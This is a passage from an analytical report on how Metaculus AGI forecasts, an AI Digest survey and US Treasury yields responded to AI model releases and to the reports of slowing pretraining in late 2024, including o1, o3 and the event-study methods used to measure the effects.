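The second forecast also has to respond to the two kinds of news in clearly different proportions from the first. Metaculus's weak AGI and general AI questions probably respond in proportions that are too similar. Suppose the second question moves by $7P - 10R$ and its date moves three months earlier. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $P = 1$, as before. But if random movement makes that date one month too early or too late, the estimate of $P$ becomes 0 or 2, and the slowdown effect becomes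 zero or twelve months. With the plateau-sensitive question, the same one-month error changes the slowdown effect by only about half a month. Errors of that size are realistic, since the weak AGI median once moved by more than three weeks in five days with no obvious cause.

Even perfect loadings can't give a unique split between the two kinds of news if they interact. A slowdown in pretraining may matter less once reasoning models offer another way forward. Suppose the slowdown alone would move the AGI date six months later, and the reasoning models alone would move it eight months earlier. Without interaction, the two together would move it two months earlier, but suppose they move it four. If the slowdown comes first, it accounts for +6 months and the reasoning models for −10. If the reasoning models come first, they account for −8 and the slowdown for +4. Both splits add up to −4, so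 a researcher can average them or follow the order in which the news arrived, but either choice is a convention that the data can't confirm.

The interaction could also go the other way. If forecasters took the slowdown as bad news for reasoning models too, the slowdown would affect their forecasts more once those models existed.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi wanted to know whether investors take seriously the idea that AI will transform the economy. People have less reason to save for the future if they expect to be much richer by then, or if they don't expect to live that long. In the simplest economic models, either belief should push up long-term interest rates, even on bonds unrelated to technology companies. News about AI should therefore affect the yields of US Treasury bonds, including TIPS, which protect the holder from inflation.

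The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four developers appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. Seven of the dates fall in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

To sort good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked how the median on Metaculus's general AI question moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases, which they labelled "faster", and later around 13, which they labelled "slower".

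With so many releases in 2025, the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this by using a regression, following Björkegren. For the daily change in a yield, $\Delta y_t$, it has the form

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau \in F} \sum_{j=-b}^{s} \alpha^F_j \, \mathbb{1}\{t = \tau + j\} + \sum_{\tau \in S} \sum_{j=-b}^{s} \alpha^S_j \, \mathbb{1}\{t = \tau + j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

$F$ and $S$ are the sets of faster and slower releases. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{t = \tau + j\}$ is 1 if day $t$ falls $j$ trading days after release $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the yield change that the releases don't explain. The coefficient $\alpha^F_j$ is the typical yield change $j$ days after a faster release. The sum of the coefficients across the window is the total effect.

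28 February 2025 was one trading day after the release of GPT-4.5 and four after that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The regression treats that day's yield change as the sum of a "day 1" effect and a "day 4" effect. It can estimate each because the gaps between other releases differ, so day 1 of one release doesn't always coincide with day 4 of another. This assumes that all releases in a group have the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that if effects differ between releases, the coefficients mix effects from different days, but they consider this better than ignoring the overlap.

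They checked the results with three tests:

- The permutation test compares the estimates with those from 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of releases in each calendar year the same.
- The time-shift test keeps the release dates and slides the whole yield series backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It doesn't require random release dates, but it does require yields to behave in a similar way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last window, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.
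- The rank test asks whether the releases with the largest moves towards an earlier AGI date were also those with the largest falls in yields.

Average yields at some bond maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around the releases, and the falls were concentrated in the faster group. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values in the table for testing many maturities at once.

| Test | Trading days either side | All releases | Faster | Slower |
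|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

A low p-value for one group and a high one for the other don't prove that the groups differ, because the slower group is smaller and its estimate may just be imprecise. The rank test checks this more directly. For ten-year Treasury bonds, the correlation between the two changes is about 0.50 in the 15-day windows, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. In the 30-day windows, the correlation falls to about 0.15 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441. This may be partly because Andrews and Farboodi measured the forecast over 15 days either side in both cases, so the 30-day version compares twelve weeks of bond trading with six weeks of forecasting.

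The results hold up reasonably well in other checks. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, so the collapse could have affected the results. The fall in yields around faster releases remains when Andrews and Farboodi drop any single date, though dropping certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant. It also remains at long maturities when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

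The fall in yields is odd because, in the simplest models, good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, such a model implies that each release reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For instance, the gains from AI might go to shareholders while bond buyers fall behind, or faster growth might make government debt safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

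Yields also didn't rise around the slower releases, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. They found that Metaculus's probability of AI matching human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. Nearly all of these increases come from 2022 and 2023, because the probability has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023, with little room to rise.

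Drift may be another reason. Andrews and Farboodi used the raw change in the median without subtracting the expected change. Over six weeks, drift alone would move the median later, so they would have labelled a release "slower" even if it contained no news. Some of the 13 slower releases may therefore have been neutral or even mildly encouraging.

### Why the study leaves late 2024 open

The study explains changes in bond yields and takes the changes in the forecast as given. A release counts as "faster" if the forecast AGI date moved earlier during its window, whatever caused the move. If o3 moved the median earlier during another model's window, the study would attribute the change to that model. This matters little for estimating how bonds respond to AI news in general, but it means the study assumes which news moved the forecast instead of testing it.

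The main sample also has no event between o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025. With windows of 15 trading days, the calculation leaves out everything from early October to early January. Windows of 30 trading days start in mid-December and so include o3, but only as part of the run-up to the January releases. They still miss the slowdown reports, and newspaper reports about disappointing training runs wouldn't have qualified as events anyway because every event is a model release.

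The first version of the study included the December 2024 releases of the full o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 as events. But Andrews and Farboodi then used only releases whose whole window fell within 2023 and 2024, which ruled out Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. When they left o1 out as a check, the fall in yields became somewhat larger. That is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the window around the full o1 also contained o3.

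In an appendix to the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, five of which fall in the gap. These don't separate the two kinds of news either. The window around R1-Lite-Preview runs from late October to mid-December and contains both the slowdown reports and the full o1. The window around DeepSeek-V3 contains the full o1, Sutskever's talk and o3. The "faster" or "slower" label for each release would reflect the net effect on the median of all the news in its window.

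The September 2025 version comes closest to treating the forecasts as the outcome. In it, Andrews and Farboodi reported that some Metaculus dates for AI capabilities moved earlier around model releases in 2023 and 2024, while others showed no effect. They took this as a sign that some of the progress had pleasantly surprised forecasters, at least. But the finding pools two years of releases, most of them ordinary chat models.

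A researcher could reuse the regression to estimate how pretraining news and reasoning news each affected the daily change in an AGI median. But the period has several releases of reasoning models and only one clear case of bad news about pretraining, the slowdown reports. Estimating a typical effect requires repeated events. With only one, the estimated effect of the slowdown reports would be whatever the median happened to do in November, after allowing for the typical effect of a reasoning release, since R1-Lite-Preview came out that month too.

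### Open and closed models

Björkegren's study shows how much the choice of events can change the result. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the mostly closed ones in the original study. His sample has 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed, released between November 2022 and August 2025. By 15 business days after a release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

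These real data show the same kind of cancellation as the invented example. Someone who studied only the pooled releases would have concluded that investors ignore AI news. Björkegren could separate the two effects because he had more than 20 events of each kind and could classify each one by its licence. He is cautious about the reason for the difference. The rise around open models is the less certain of the two effects, because in some of his checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

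He also split the releases by whether the general AI median had moved earlier or later, and found no consistent difference in yields. His split includes open models, which affect yields in the opposite direction from closed ones, so the two types may offset each other within each half. Among closed models alone, yields fell more around releases that coincided with earlier AGI dates, though he describes those estimates as extremely imprecise. This makes his results easier to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's, with which they seem to conflict, particularly as all the models in their main sample come from flagship series with closed weights.

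Forecast AGI dates moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. Björkegren plots the change in the general AI median for each release, from 15 business days before it to 15 after, but neither he nor Andrews and Farboodi give a table of the values. Exact values would be of limited use for December 2024 because the window for the full o1 runs from 13 November to 27 December, so its figure also reflects R1-Lite-Preview, Sutskever's talk, o3 and DeepSeek-V3. Björkegren includes o3 as a separate event, but he dates it to its public release on 16 April 2025, almost four months after forecasters learned what it could do.

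## September to mid-December 2024: o1 and the reports of disappointing training runs

In the week OpenAI released o1-preview, Metaculus forecasters already expected AGI dates to jump. A copy of Tamay's question *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply*, with headlines from 12 and 13 September 2024, shows a probability of 80% from 526 forecasters. Anyone who expects good news to bring their own date forward should bring it forward now, but a forecaster can consistently expect a jump if they think the crowd is slow to update, or if they expect a large move and don't know its direction.

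The same page gives 48 months as the expected gap between weak AGI and superintelligence but no date for AGI itself, so it can't serve as the baseline for measuring o1-preview's effect.

### How much of o1 was a surprise

Reuters had reported on the project behind o1 under two code names. In November 2023 it wrote about Q*, a model that could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 about Strawberry, which OpenAI hoped would plan ahead and do research on the internet. On 20 August, a user opened the Metaculus question *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024), on when the press will report that OpenAI believes it has reached "level 2", or human-level reasoners. Only one person had forecast on it in the stored copy, so it is little evidence of what forecasters in general expected, but people were clearly discussing the idea before o1-preview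 came out.

People who followed this reporting expected a reasoning model of some kind. They had less reason to expect exam scores as high as o1's, or a chart showing accuracy still rising with thinking time, so most of the surprise probably came from those results.

The model OpenAI released in September, o1-preview, was weaker than the full o1, which it held back until December. According to OpenAI's release post, o1-preview solved about 45% of the AIME problems with one attempt each, compared with 74% for the full o1. OpenAI also reported that human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming and mathematics but not for some ordinary writing tasks. Forecasters could therefore have formed quite different views of AGI depending on whether they tried the model on a proof or an email.

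### Three reports in five days

The Information published the first report on 9 November, citing unnamed OpenAI employees. In May, Altman had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship model. Employees who had used or tested Orion said that it beat earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better than its predecessor on certain tasks. One employee said that Orion was better at language tasks but might not outperform previous models at coding.

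*Training Compute Scaling Saturating As Orion, Gemini 2.0, Grok 3*, a newsletter by Louie from the same week, gives some detail on the earlier optimism. When Altman spoke to staff in May, Orion had reportedly completed only 20% of its training and was already about as good as GPT-4. The disappointment was therefore about the remaining 80%, which added less than people inside the company had hoped.

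Orion had reportedly improved at language but perhaps not at code, while o1-preview had improved at code and mathematics but not at some kinds of writing. A forecaster could conclude that a system combining the two would do well at language, code and mathematics. Louie mentioned that OpenAI might integrate Orion into the o1 family.

On 11 November, Reuters added a named source, Sutskever, who said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that, after an "age of scaling", the field was back in one of "wonder and discovery". His opinion mattered because he had been such a prominent believer in scaling. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* calls him perhaps the most influential proponent of the idea that it leads to ever more capable AI. He may well have been right, but he also had a commercial reason to say that the next advance would come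 from choosing the right thing to scale, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was much smaller than its rivals and could not outspend them.

Bloomberg followed on Wednesday 13 November and extended the story to three companies. It confirmed that Orion had fallen short of expectations. Three people with knowledge of the matter told it that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini wasn't meeting internal expectations. It also reported that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. That is weaker evidence of a disappointing training run than the other two claims, since a company can delay a model that performs well.

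The reports came from three outlets and covered three companies, but they were not fully independent. The Information and Bloomberg both described Orion and may have spoken to some of the same employees. Sutskever spoke about pretraining in general rather than any particular model. None of the reports gave benchmark scores that a reader could check.

Platformer reviewed the explanations people were giving, which have very different consequences for an AGI date. One was a shortage of good new text. AI companies had already collected most of the text on the web, and text generated by their own models hadn't yet led to a breakthrough. Louie also thought this was the most likely cause, and added that training runs on clusters of more than 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips had probably disappointed the developers. If the shortage is the whole problem, developers can work around it with new data or methods,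 and AGI might come a little later. A second explanation was that no system built only from language models can reach superintelligence, because such models are poor at cause and effect and at problems with many steps. That would justify a much larger delay, but o1 was a language model, and it was much better at multi-step problems than earlier ones.

The slowdown was also partly expected. The Obsolete Newsletter notes that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, had argued in April 2024 that language models were hitting diminishing returns, and that its writer had made a similar prediction in June. Sceptics who agreed with them had presumably already allowed for this in their forecasts. For everyone else, the news was that people inside the laboratories were saying it.

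### Altman, Amodei and Google respond

OpenAI declined to comment on the reports. Altman posted "There is no wall" on X within about a day of Bloomberg's article, without disputing any specific claim. Orion could have been as disappointing as the employees said, and Altman could still have believed that OpenAI had another way forward. Platformer read the post this way, as a denial of the reports' implications rather than their claims.

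Amodei defended scaling on a podcast. He also confirmed that Anthropic still planned to release the delayed Opus model, and he expected "powerful AI" in 2026 or 2027, according to Louie. Altman had recently told Reddit users that AGI was achievable with current hardware. Because both men were raising money or had just raised it, Louie and Platformer advised some caution about their claims. Platformer still gave Amodei some credit, reasoning that many people at Anthropic would be relieved by a slowdown and would probably say so.

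On Thursday 14 November, a day after Google was reported to be among the companies with disappointing training runs, an experimental version of Gemini took first place on a closely watched leaderboard, ahead of GPT-4o. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, posted a rising-chart emoji with the words "More to come". Google may still have been disappointed internally if it had aimed for a larger lead. But a forecaster who checked the news that evening saw both the alleged slowdown and a new leading model from one of the companies it was said to affect.

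### Both kinds of news in the same article

The Information also reported that OpenAI was trying to speed up its progress again, partly through its recent work on o1. Reuters quoted Noam Brown on how much a poker program had gained from 20 seconds of thinking time. Readers who finished either article learned that pretraining was in trouble and that OpenAI had a promising alternative.

Commentators gave the same mixed account. Platformer announced a wall in its headline but added below it that the wall might matter less than readers would guess. Louie accepted that the training runs had probably disappointed, but he thought having models think longer was now the most effective path to progress and expected companies to shift their effort there. He also pointed out that cloud providers were securing nuclear power for future training clusters, which would be strange if they believed larger runs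 were no longer worthwhile.

When one article contains both kinds of news, no record of the median forecast can separate their effects, however detailed, because each reader responds to the article as a whole. Two announcements in the same week are a less serious problem for attribution, since a sufficiently detailed record could show how the forecasts changed between them.

### R1-Lite, the full o1 and Sutskever's talk

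DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. The short gap was arguably the main news. If a smaller Chinese laboratory could reproduce the approach that quickly, the approach didn't depend on a secret only OpenAI had, and other companies would soon be improving it too. That pushes forecast AGI dates earlier, so any forecast recorded after 20 November may combine a delayed reaction to the slowdown reports with a new reaction to DeepSeek.

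The release of the full o1 on 5 December should have had a smaller effect, because OpenAI had already published the model's main scores. According to Louie, the model had also leaked in early November, when users found they could reach it by changing part of a web address and reported that it could analyse images. The December release mainly confirmed that OpenAI could deliver what it had described.

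Sutskever's NeurIPS talk on 13 December received a lot of attention, but he had told Reuters most of it a month earlier. In the talk he mainly added a reason for the pretraining slowdown (the limited supply of human text) and some possible next steps, including synthetic data and o1-style thinking time. He also warned that the behaviour of reasoning systems would be harder to predict. The talk came only a week before o3 was announced, so few forecasters would have had time to respond to it separately.

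### Dating the November forecasts

The period from 9 November to 19 December begins with the bad news about pretraining and ends before o3. It contains one reading of the weak AGI date that we can place within a week. casens, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, and Metaculus shows the weak AGI date beside it as a related question. The date is 2 October 2027. The newest headline on the page is from 17 November and an archive stored the copy on 23 November, so the reading comes from 8 to 14 days after The Information's report, just before or just after R1-Lite-Preview. (Metaculus may have refreshed the related dates less often than the headlines, in which case it is a little older.)

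That headline, from Business Insider, was "Those bold AGI predictions are suddenly looking stretched". It appeared beside the forecasts on the page, so at least some Metaculus users must have known about the slowdown story.

The other copies take more work. These are the readings that probably belong to the period:

| Question | Median date | Forecasters | Evidence for when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 12 November 2027 | 1,516 | Fewer forecasters than the next copy |
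| Weak AGI | 21 October 2027 | 1,523 | Fewer forecasters than a copy stored on 22 December |
| Weak AGI | 2 October 2027 | Not shown | Headline of 17 November, stored 23 November |
| General AI | 29 November 2031 | 1,421 | Fewer forecasters than a copy stored on 22 December |
| General AI | 31 July 2032 | Not shown | Appears on the weak AGI copy with 1,523 |

The page design slightly narrows the possible dates of the copies with 1,516, 1,523 and 1,421 forecasters. *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced Metaculus's new site on 7 October, although Tamay's question shows that a test version was already public in September. Copies stored on 22 December show a range of dates next to the median. The page by casens, from late November, doesn't, and neither do the three copies, so the three probably date from between September and mid-December,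 before Metaculus added the range.

Forecaster counts give rough dates for two copies of the Metaculus weak AGI question, one with 1,523 forecasters and the other with 1,516. The copy from 22 December 2024 shows 1,531. In the summer of 2025, about eleven people a month joined the question. At that pace, the copy with 1,523 dates from about 30 November and the copy with 1,516 from about 11 November. Between December 2024 and July 2025 the average was nearer 19 a month, which would date them to about 9 December and 28 November, respectively.

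The copy with 1,523 also gives 42.2 months for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence and 19.7 months on a similar question, exactly the figures on the page by casens. In September the first figure was 48 months. The match suggests that the copy and the page are close in time, but it doesn't show which is older, because a question with 283 forecasters can go for weeks without a new forecast.

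This leaves three possible orders for the weak AGI readings, and they tell different stories:

| Order of the readings | What the median did |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 21 October, 2 October 2027 | Moved steadily earlier, by six weeks in all |
| 12 November, 2 October, 21 October 2027 | Moved six weeks earlier, then almost three weeks later |
| 2 October, 12 November, 21 October 2027 | Moved six weeks later, then three weeks earlier |

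We would expect the third order if the slowdown reports had pushed the date back and reasoning models had then brought it forward again. This order requires the copy with 1,516 forecasters to be from after about 20 November, which is possible at the faster pace but not at the slower one. Under the first two orders, the date moved earlier while the press was reporting a slowdown. All these changes are small, and only the change of six weeks stands out slightly from the median's usual movement in quiet weeks.

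### The general AI date

The difference on the general AI question is much larger, at eight months, but no easier to interpret. The copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* with 1,421 forecasters gives a median of 29 November 2031, and the other reading is 31 July 2032. The copy of 22 December gives 1 January 2032. If the 2031 date came first, the median moved eight months later during the autumn and then seven months earlier by 22 December. If the 2032 date came first, it moved eight months earlier and then one month later.

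Forecaster counts don't settle it here either. The 22 December copy has 1,437 forecasters, sixteen more than the copy with the forecast of 2031. The question gained roughly 35 forecasters a month over the following year, and at that rate the earlier copy would be from about 8 December. If only a dozen a month joined in late 2024, it would be from about 12 November. The forecast of 2032 could have appeared before or after either day.

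An eight-month shift is also a small change on this question, because forecasters spread their probability over many years. In the copy with 1,421 forecasters, the middle half of the distribution runs from June 2027 to April 2042, and one percentage point covers about two months just before the median and about five months just after it. An eight-month shift therefore needs only two to four percentage points of probability to move across the median. If the sixteen newcomers were the most recent people to forecast, they could have held up to 19% of the weight and caused a shift of that size without anyone else changing their mind.

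### Other questions that might have moved

A slowdown in pretraining should affect some other forecasts more directly than an AGI date. If the reports had convinced people that current methods were a dead end, they should have become less confident that the first AGI would use deep learning, the family of methods behind all these models. Barnett asked about this in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning*. A copy of the question with headlines up to 12 October gives a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. A copy stored on 23 November, with headlines from 14 November, gives the same median and a mean of 85.1%.

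The unchanged forecast is weak evidence about what people thought, because almost nobody visited the question between the two copies. Both show 267 forecasters, so nobody had joined, and the tiny change in the mean suggests that very few people had revised. A forecaster could also have lost faith in larger pretraining runs and kept the 95%, since o1 uses deep learning too.

The gap between weak AGI and superintelligence shrank from 48 months in mid-September to 42.2 by the second half of November. If forecasters had concluded that progress was slowing, we might have expected the gap to grow. But those ten weeks include most of the response to o1-preview, and about 17 active forecasters can substantially shift the median on a question of that size.

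The plateau question would be the best measure if there were two dated readings of it. The only Metaculus copy may predate the slowdown reports, and a single reading can't show a change. The GPT-5 question by the Metaculus user H559 (2023) resolved to 7 August 2025, nine months after the reports, but that date doesn't show how long forecasters in November expected to wait.

### Whether a flat forecast means no effect

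The weak AGI readings all fall within six weeks. Forecasters may have been unmoved by the reports of a wall, but slow updating could produce the same readings. Suppose everyone who entered a forecast after 9 November moved their date three months later. If two people a day did so, their forecasts would hold about 30% of the weight after two weeks, and the median would move by a little under a month, which is hard to tell from noise. At ten people a day, they would hold about 84%, and the median would move by about two and a half months. A three-month shift would therefore probably be visible on the page by casens if the question was busy, but not if it was quiet. Only seven forecasters joined between the copies showing 1,516 and 1,523, which doesn't suggest a rush, although earlier forecasters may have been revising too.

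These readings need to be compared with a median from before 9 November, and the only candidate is the copy with 1,516 forecasters. It is old enough if fewer than about ten or eleven people a month joined the question that autumn, which is close to the pace of the following summer. In that case the median date moved earlier after the reports, and a large slowdown effect looks unlikely unless the reasoning news more than offset it. If the copy is newer, there is no baseline. The median could then have been in the spring of 2027 before the reports and moved back six months by the time anyone stored a copy, though the readings show no sign of this.

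The flat readings look slightly more optimistic after adjusting for drift. If people were updating regularly, the passing of time alone would have made the weak AGI date perhaps three to six weeks later over the 40 days from 9 November to 19 December. Drift matters less for the six-week delay in the third order. If the copy with 1,516 forecasters is from about 28 November, the date moved by those six weeks in less than two weeks, and drift could explain only part of that.

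The hardest possibility to rule out is that the two pieces of news offset each other. A reader of The Information's article could have added four months to their AGI date because of Orion and subtracted four because of o1, leaving their forecast unchanged even though the slowdown had affected it. Even Metaculus's full history of the median wouldn't show this. Detecting it would require the forecasters' own explanations or a second forecast that is more sensitive to a plateau.

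The next weak AGI reading, from the copy of the page stored on 22 December, is 30 May 2027, more than four months earlier than any other reading. That copy has a survey banner that also appears on Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, stored the same day, but the banner doesn't show whether the forecasts on the page were made before or after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December.

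## December 2024: o3 and the survey it interrupted

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of product announcements. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that the company had not explained how the model worked or said when customers could use it. Forecasters who wanted to react before the new year had little evidence except benchmark scores.

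| Benchmark | o3's reported score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 25.2% | 2% for existing models |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation | 5% for GPT-4o |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 71.7% | 48.9% for o1 |

Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* also gives a score of 96.7% on AIME, but o1 had already done well on that exam. The FrontierMath result was the bigger surprise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had published that benchmark less than two months earlier, and its problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

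François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, pointed out that language models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote, in a passage Willison (2024) quoted the same day.

Some of the scores later looked less impressive. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath itself, its best result for o3 was about 18.7%. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. ARC Prize added a note in April 2025 that the o3 OpenAI had just released was not the version it had tested. But 18.7% is still about nine times the previous record, and forecasters in December could not have known any of these later results. (AI systems have since gone much further. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch declared even FrontierMath's hardest tier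 saturated in September 2026.)

### A report on GPT-5 the same evening

Late on the same Friday, the Wall Street Journal published a long report on OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5. According to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the project was over budget, months behind schedule and not certain to work, and the world might not have enough data to make it succeed. SiliconANGLE's article on o3 is time-stamped 5:41 that afternoon, so the two stories probably appeared only hours apart.

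A forecaster who returned to Metaculus on Saturday could have read both pieces of news, so even a complete daily record of the median AGI forecast would show only their combined effect.

The report was probably the less surprising of the two, because readers had known about Orion's problems since 9 November. It also repeated a point from Sutskever's talk a week earlier. An extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) quotes him calling data "the fossil fuel of AI". But the delays and costs were worse than some readers would have assumed. Like the November reports, the article covered both the pretraining slowdown and the reasoning models. An abstract of Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, mentions diminishing returns from larger datasets and lists reasoning models among the ways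 OpenAI hoped to get round them.

### Forecasts from before and after o3

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, was collecting forecasts when o3 was announced. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall a lot of discussion at the time about whether AI scaling was hitting a wall. Their survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. It asked eleven questions about the end of 2025: five on benchmark scores, four on how OpenAI would rate the risks of its models, one on the revenue of three AI companies, and one on how many Americans would see technology as the country's biggest problem.

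The organisers, AI Digest and AI Futures Project, later scored 413 of the respondents. Of these, 138 had answered before o3 and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

This survey is the closest thing we have to a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides people into groups roughly at random. People who answered in January could take o3's results into account, while those who answered in early December could not. Both groups answered the same questions, and we know whether each forecast came before or after the announcement, which we don't know for the forecasts behind a Metaculus median.

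The survey can't measure the effect of the slowdown reports in the same way. It opened three weeks after the first of them, so both groups had had time to read about the alleged slowdown. Measuring that effect would have required a third group, surveyed in October.

These are Epoch's published results for the five benchmarks and revenue. The forecasts are medians for all respondents, combining those from before and after o3.

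| Question | Baseline before o3 | Baseline after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

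On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Revenue is annualised by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. The 24% figure for o3 on FrontierMath is AI Digest's own estimate, which accounts for the cost of running o3 compared with paying people.

### What happened to the FrontierMath forecasts

The write-ups give enough detail to work out the median forecast before and after the announcement only for FrontierMath. Epoch AI says the median was "around 30%" below the outcome before o3 and around 10% above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median. So the median forecast rose from about 11% to about 51%.

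Part of that rise was automatic. Respondents were forecasting the best score by the end of 2025, and anyone who believed OpenAI's figures now knew it would be at least 24%. They could no longer forecast 11%, whatever they thought about future progress.

Whether o3 also made people expect faster progress depends on how progress is measured. Before o3, the median respondent expected the record to rise from 2% to 11% in about a year. Afterwards, the expected rise was from 24% to 51%, three times as many percentage points. But small gains near zero can represent large improvements, and measured by the odds of solving a problem, the expected progress was smaller after o3. The odds rise sixfold between 2% and 11%, but only a little over threefold between 24% and 51%.

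The survey therefore shows that people changed their minds about how good AI already was at mathematics. It gives much weaker evidence that they expected faster improvement from then on, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on both AI's current ability and how fast it improves.

Traders on Manifold were similarly surprised. The market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, based on the survey question, divided scores below 30% into several ranges but put everything from 30% to 100% in one. By January 2025 traders gave that top range an 89% chance, and the page directed them to a replacement market with more useful ranges.

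### Questions o3 affected less directly

The late respondents may simply have been more optimistic. If so, their forecasts should have been higher on nearly everything, because people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to do so on most of the others. If o3 raised their forecasts, the largest increases should have been on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, for which OpenAI had published scores, with smaller changes on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue.

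RE-Bench is a useful intermediate case because its baseline hardly changed. Binksmith and colleagues say that RE-Bench forecasts made after the announcement were "generally more bullish", but they don't say by how much. This could be because more optimistic people joined, or because respondents reasoned that a model so much better at mathematics and programming would also be better at AI research. The 40-point rise for FrontierMath is hard to explain by a change of respondents alone.

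SWE-bench Verified is a less direct test than it looks, because AI Digest didn't accept o3's 71.7% as a record. OpenAI had given the model five attempts at each problem, and the survey allowed one. The accepted record rose from 55% to 62% in December and had reached 70% by May. A respondent who had read the rules closely would have seen o3's score as a strong hint about 2025, but not as a new minimum for their forecast.

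According to Epoch AI, the organisers also updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after the launch, and some respondents still seem to have reasoned from the old SWE-bench score of 55%. Early respondents saw a score of 2% beside the FrontierMath question, along with a comment from the mathematician Terence Tao that the problems were extremely challenging. People who saw the updated score of 24% may have given a higher forecast partly because the number was in front of them.

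### How far to trust the comparison

Nobody took the survey twice, so the people who answered before o3 were different from those who answered after it. AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter, social media and personal networks. Well-known forecasters shared their answers, which may have brought in their followers. Responses rose only modestly, from about seven a day before o3 to nine a day after it, but the kind of person responding could still have changed.

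We could check this by comparing the two groups' years of experience in AI, which the survey asked about and o3 couldn't have changed. If the groups had similar experience, we could be more confident that the news explains the difference. Comparing their expectations about human-level AI would be less helpful, because o3 might have changed those too.

Other AI news also came out during the survey. Some of the early group answered before the full o1 was released and others after. Late respondents could also have read about GPT-5's delays and DeepSeek-V3, and the survey closed on the day DeepSeek released R1. The GPT-5 report presumably made some late respondents more pessimistic about progress. If so, the comparison slightly understates the effect of o3.

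The survey's main limitation as evidence about AGI dates is that nearly all its questions were about the following year. One question did ask when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2030. AI Digest published a before-and-after comparison for each of the eleven forecasts for 2025, but not for this question. Splitting the answers to this question at 20 December would be a much better test than anything we can infer from FrontierMath.

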